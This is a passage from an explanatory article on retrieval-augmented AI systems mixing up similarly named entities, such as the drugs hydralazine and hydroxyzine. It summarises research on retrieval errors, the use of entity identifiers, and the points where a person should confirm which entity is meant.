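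| Passage | Match with the drug | Match with the kind of question | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| How to store hydralazine | 1.0 | 0.3 | 1.3 |
| What hydroxyzine is used for | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.7 |

The search returns the second passage because it answers the question, even though it is about the wrong drug. *Cost-Efficient RAG for Entity Matching with LLMs* (2026) reports a similar case, in which a vector search for information about a home design program returned an entry on landscape architects.

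In *Simple Entity-Centric Questions Challenge Dense Retrievers*, Sciavolino, Zhong and colleagues (2021) compared BM25, a keyword search method, with DPR, then a popular vector method, on simple questions such as "Where was Arve Furset born?". They measured how often the answer appeared in the first 20 Wikipedia passages each method retrieved. BM25 succeeded on 72.0% of the questions and DPR on 49.7%. For birthplaces, the figures were 75.3% and 25.4%. But DPR did better on an established set of more varied questions, scoring 80.1% to BM25's 64.4%.

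DPR did well with the most common entities and much worse with rare ones, while BM25 was less sensitive to rarity. Further training on birthplace questions raised DPR's score on them to 73.9%, even though the training examples shared no tokens with the test examples. Retraining only the passage encoder achieved almost as much, but retraining only the question encoder did not. Before this training, the vectors of the relevant passages were bunched together, which made it hard to tell one person's page from another's.

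The researchers did not report whose pages were returned instead. Chen and colleagues' AmbER tests, also from 2021, address confusable names more directly because they use entities that share a name. According to Sciavolino and colleagues' summary, performance on these tests was much worse for rare entities than for common ones.

Vector search has since caught up with BM25 on the same questions. The table combines results from Yamada, Ri and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Injection of Entity Knowledge into Dense Retrievers*, with one from *Salient Phrase Aware Dense Retrieval* (2021), which tested both methods together. The DPR model in the table was trained on more sets of questions than the one that scored 49.7%.

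| Search method | Answer in the first 20 passages (%) |
|---|---|
| DPR | 56.8 |
| BM25 | 71.2 |
| Three newer vector methods | 70.8 to 72.4 |
| DPR and BM25 together | 73.3 |
| Newer vector method with added entity knowledge | 76.8 |

The best result came from giving the search a separate vector for each entity that the question might mention. Yamada and colleagues built these vectors from Wikipedia passages about each entity, with its name hidden. The vector for hydralazine would reflect blood pressure and arteries instead of the letters "hydr", which should help with confusable pairs. But the program still has to match the name in the question to the right vector, and the researchers did not test names chosen for their similarity.

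Running both kinds of search makes sense for specialist names, and *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (2025) recommends it for retrieval in general. The same paper describes a question about two companies where the top passages all concerned only one of them. The same could happen when a nurse asks how hydralazine differs from hydroxyzine, and the model might then describe the missing drug from memory.

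### Memory can bias the search too

Embedding models are built from language models, so they also store facts, and those facts can influence which passages they rank highest. In *Search-by-Answer Bias in Retrieval Models*, Avigad, Ravfogel and Goldberg (2026) wrote pairs of one-sentence passages that were identical except for the answer, and measured how strongly each of eight embedding models expected each answer. The more a model expected one answer over the other, the more it favored the passage containing that answer, with correlations of 0.21 to 0.52. The correlations were weaker, but still positive, when the passage with the expected answer no longer addressed the question.

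If an embedding model associated hydralazine with itching, this bias could move pages about hydroxyzine up the list. This is an inference, because Avigad and colleagues used only cases where the model already favored the answer recorded in a database of facts. Their passages were also much simpler than real documents.

Other pages are hard to find regardless of what the model expects. In *With Argus Eyes*, Taghavi, Modarressi and colleagues (2026) searched for entities using descriptions of related ones, such as a church and its architectural style. Each search ranked 800 candidates. Contriever, an older embedding model, put the right one in the first 50 only about 11% of the time, compared with about 6% by chance. Newer models did better but also had blind spots. The researchers could partly predict these blind spots from an entity's vector before running any searches, and adding background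 text about the affected entities improved the results. A hospital could run a similar check on its drug library, but it would need to add searches where the competing pages have similar names.

### Reading the wrong thing into the page

A model can also find a page about something with a similar name and misapply it. Stanford HAI's *Generating Medical Errors* describes a model that recommended a starting dose of 360 joules for a monophasic defibrillator, which sends current through the patient in one direction. The model cited a real source, but that source discussed only biphasic defibrillators, which send current both ways and use less energy.

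More recent results also show models misapplying passages. In *Open Foundation Models in Healthcare* (2025), four models filled in prescription details, such as doses and contraindications (reasons a patient must not take a drug). Retrieval raised their accuracy by only 0.3 to 1.9 percentage points, with GPT-5.6 Luna going from 82.0% to 82.4%. It helped with doses and contraindications, but several models did worse on warnings or on the patient's other illnesses.

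Even when a search identifies the right drug, it may not find the fact the model needs. *LABEL* (2026) reports that retrieval fails far more often for a drug's contraindications than for its uses. A model may then take the lack of a warning as a sign of safety. In *Retrieval Augmented Large Language Model System for Comprehensive Drug Contraindications* (2025), a system correctly flagged 29 dangerous drug combinations when it found evidence against them, but called another 21 safe when it found no evidence.

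*Legal RAG Bench* (2026) divided the errors of legal research systems into failed searches, faulty reasoning and invention. The choice of embedding model, which handles the search, affected accuracy more than the choice of language model did. With the best embedding model, far fewer searches failed, so a larger share of the remaining errors came from the language model.

### What one wrong page in ten can do

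An invented example illustrates how much a page about a similarly named drug can reduce accuracy. Suppose a search for hydralazine finds the right page 85% of the time, hydroxyzine's page 10% of the time and neither 5% of the time. The model answers correctly 97% of the time with the right page, 10% with hydroxyzine's page and 60% with neither.

| Page found | Share of questions | Correct when this page is found | Correct answers (% of all questions) | Wrong answers (% of all questions) |
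|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hydralazine | 85% | 97% | 82.45 | 2.55 |
| Hydroxyzine | 10% | 10% | 1.00 | 9.00 |
| Neither | 5% | 60% | 3.00 | 2.00 |
| Total | 100% | | 86.45 | 13.55 |

The model answers about 86% of the questions correctly, compared with the 60% it would get right from memory. But two-thirds of the remaining errors (9.00 of 13.55 percentage points) come from the page for the similarly named entity. Many of these would be swap errors with a real citation, which makes them harder to notice than a guess.

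If the model read the right page perfectly, the total would rise only to 89%. It would rise to about 91%, with the same search, if a program compared the name on each page with the name in the question, discarded hydroxyzine's page and let the model answer from memory. If the model instead declined to answer in those cases, wrong answers would fall to about 4.6% of all questions. The last two figures assume that the program never discards the right page, which is harder to guarantee when pages use brand names or old names.

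### When the page contradicts the memory

The 97% in the example also assumes the model nearly always answers from the page. Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026) tested this in *Memory vs. Context?* with 31 open models of up to 32 billion parameters. They gave each model a false statement, such as that London is the capital of Poland, and then asked it for the capital. Across six kinds of fact, the models gave the answer learned in training 24% of the time on average. The rate ranged from 7% for the founders and headquarters of companies to 58% for countries' official languages. The low figures are partly explained by some of the smaller models never having learned the fact.

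Larger models answered from memory more often, but the wording of the prompt could matter more than size. In Qwen3-14B, replacing the question with a sentence that began "Of course" changed the share of answers from memory by up to 95 percentage points, according to the results section (the abstract gives a maximum of 80). A fluent passage supporting the false claim made every model more likely to repeat it. Adding statements about other countries' capitals generally made the Pythia models less likely to do so. Likewise, if a search returns one page about hydralazine among several about other drugs, the other pages might weaken the influence of the right one.

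This experiment set a correct memory against incorrect text, but a developer trying to fix a mix-up wants a correct page to overrule a false memory. A model that always relies on its prompt would correct its confusion about hydralazine, but it would also answer from a page about hydroxyzine that the search returned by mistake. The page therefore has to be about the right entity before a developer instructs the model to trust it.

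*MemConflict* (Tao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) examined a related problem in memory systems, which store facts from a user's earlier conversations for a chatbot to use later. The researchers simulated 12 users with long histories and added distractors, which were true facts about other people in the user's life. For example, a history might include where the user's sister lives as well as where the user lives. All six systems gave more correct answers and found the right memory more often without the distractors, though the best system improved only modestly.

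The study also separates failed searches from failures to use what the search found. For facts that had changed over time, a system called LangMem had the right memory among its first three results for 78% of the questions but answered only 50% correctly. But across most systems and question types, failed searches caused more of the errors. The distractors were about related people, not people with similar names, so the results show that facts about a related person can interfere, but not how much a similar name adds to the interference.

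### Replacing the name with an identifier

Entity linking is meant to identify which entity a question is about before the search begins. A program finds the name in the question, collects possible matches from a reference list, chooses one and uses its identifier to fetch the page. In RxNorm, the US National Library of Medicine's list of drug names, hydralazine is 5470 and hydroxyzine is 5553. If every page is labelled with these identifiers, a search for 5470 cannot return a page labelled only with 5553.

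The program should look the identifier up in the list, because a number that a language model writes from memory can be valid but belong to the wrong entity. In RxNorm, 5487 is hydrochlorothiazide, a blood pressure drug, and 5489 is hydrocodone, an opioid. In the CAS registry of chemicals, sodium nitrate (7631-99-4) and sodium nitrite (7632-00-0) are consecutive entries. The last digit of a CAS number is a check digit calculated from the others, which catches most typing errors but can't catch a valid number for the wrong salt.

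Models often get identifiers wrong when they produce them from memory. Soroush and colleagues reported in 2024 that GPT-4 gave the exact code for only about a third of the descriptions they took from ICD-10-CM, the American list of diagnosis codes. Newer models probably do better, but a lookup is still worthwhile because it takes almost no effort.

A lookup can still fail, because people don't always use the name on the list:

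- *Synonyms.* The program has to follow the link from the brand name Atarax to hydroxyzine. Some brand names also mean different drugs in different countries. Flomax is tamsulosin, a prostate drug, in the United States, but in Italy it has been the name of an anti-inflammatory drug. An American list could give an exact match for the wrong drug.
- *Old names.* GBIF, an international database of species records, links many outdated names to current ones, so *Pleurotus japonicus* should lead to *Omphalotus japonicus*. If GBIF's matching service can't find a species, it may return the genus instead. For an *Amanita*, that would leave open whether the mushroom is a delicacy or deadly.
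- *Misspellings.* "Hydrolazine" is one edit from hydralazine and two from hydroxyzine. "Hydrolyzine" is the reverse. A program that silently picks the nearest name could therefore switch drugs because of a single letter.

For court cases, the citation is the identifier, and free services such as CourtListener can look it up. The program should check that the name, court and year all match, because the *Zicherman* citation in *Mata v. Avianca* combined a real case name with the page of an unrelated case.

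Where a list has no reliable identifiers, a lookup has to rely on the name. In *Beyond Similarity Search* (2026), a question about Monica Lozano produced an answer that included companies belonging to Mariano and Santiago Lozano. Companies interviewed for *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in Industry* (2025) also reported difficulty telling whether two entries referred to the same entity or merely had similar names.

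Accuracy varies widely with the kind of name. SapBERT, a 2020 model from the University of Cambridge that matches medical names to records, ranked the right record first for about 96% of the chemical names in one collection of research papers. In a collection covering many more kinds of medical term, it did so for only about half. Both tests are several years old, and neither focused on pairs of easily confused names, for which accuracy could be much lower.

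Delaying the choice between entities can also help. Yamada and colleagues compared a linker that commits to one entity with a simple dictionary that keeps every candidate for an ambiguous name. Each question contained exactly one entity, and the linker found an average of 0.93 per question, while the dictionary found 0.97. The search worked about equally well with either. For a misspelled drug name, keeping both candidates would let the program ask the user which one they meant.

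### Errors in a medical search tool

OpenEvidence is a medical search tool that answers questions from published research, so it is a good place to look for mix-ups that persist even when a model retrieves sources. Its developer says almost two-thirds of American physicians actively use it. UW–Madison School of Pharmacy's *UW Researchers Flag Errors in Popular AI Clinical Tool* (2026) describes a study in which Jessica Bergsbaken and colleagues found mistakes in the tool's advice. It gave wrong dosing recommendations for a heart medication, including a dangerously high dose, and answered a question about managing a miscarriage by summarizing research that didn't apply.

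UW–Madison School of Pharmacy does not attribute either error to similar names. The dose could in principle belong to another drug, and a pharmacist could check whether any drug with a similar name is normally given at that dose. Without such a match, the error is evidence that retrieval can fail, but not that the tool confused two drugs.

Lotan, Omar and colleagues (2026), in *Reference Quality of OpenEvidence across Five Medical Specialties*, examined all 4,979 citations in OpenEvidence's answers to 150 prompts and confirmed none as fabricated, but did not check whether the sources supported the answers. *OpenEvidence Clinical Question-Answering Platform*, a review of eleven studies published between 2024 and 2026, also found that the tool avoided fabricated citations but sometimes misinterpreted accurate ones. Retrieval seems to have largely stopped this tool from inventing sources, but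 a real source can still be about the wrong drug, dose or patient.

### Where a person should confirm the entity

The best time to ask the user which drug they meant is after the program has chosen a record and before it fetches the page. Once a fluent answer about hydroxyzine is on the screen, the user has less reason to question the name. An identifier alone would mean nothing to most users, so the program should show how the candidates differ, for example "hydralazine, for high blood pressure" and "hydroxyzine, for itching or anxiety".

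A program shouldn't prompt users to confirm the name every time, or they may start to ignore the prompts, which is also a risk with hospital alerts. It could prompt them only when the match is inexact, the name appears on a list of names that get confused, or the stated purpose doesn't fit the drug.

When a mistake could do serious harm, someone should check the entity again, against something other than the model's answer, before acting. A pharmacist can compare the drug with the original prescription and the patient's diagnosis, and a chemist can compare the structure with the label on the bottle. A lawyer has to read the holding in the decision itself. Checking a wild mushroom requires a specialist and the whole specimen.

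Neither retrieval nor linking can detect that the user typed the wrong name. A nurse who means hydralazine but types "hydroxyzine" will get the right identifier and an accurate page for hydroxyzine. If the model asks what the patient is taking the drug for, the nurse has a chance to notice the mistake.
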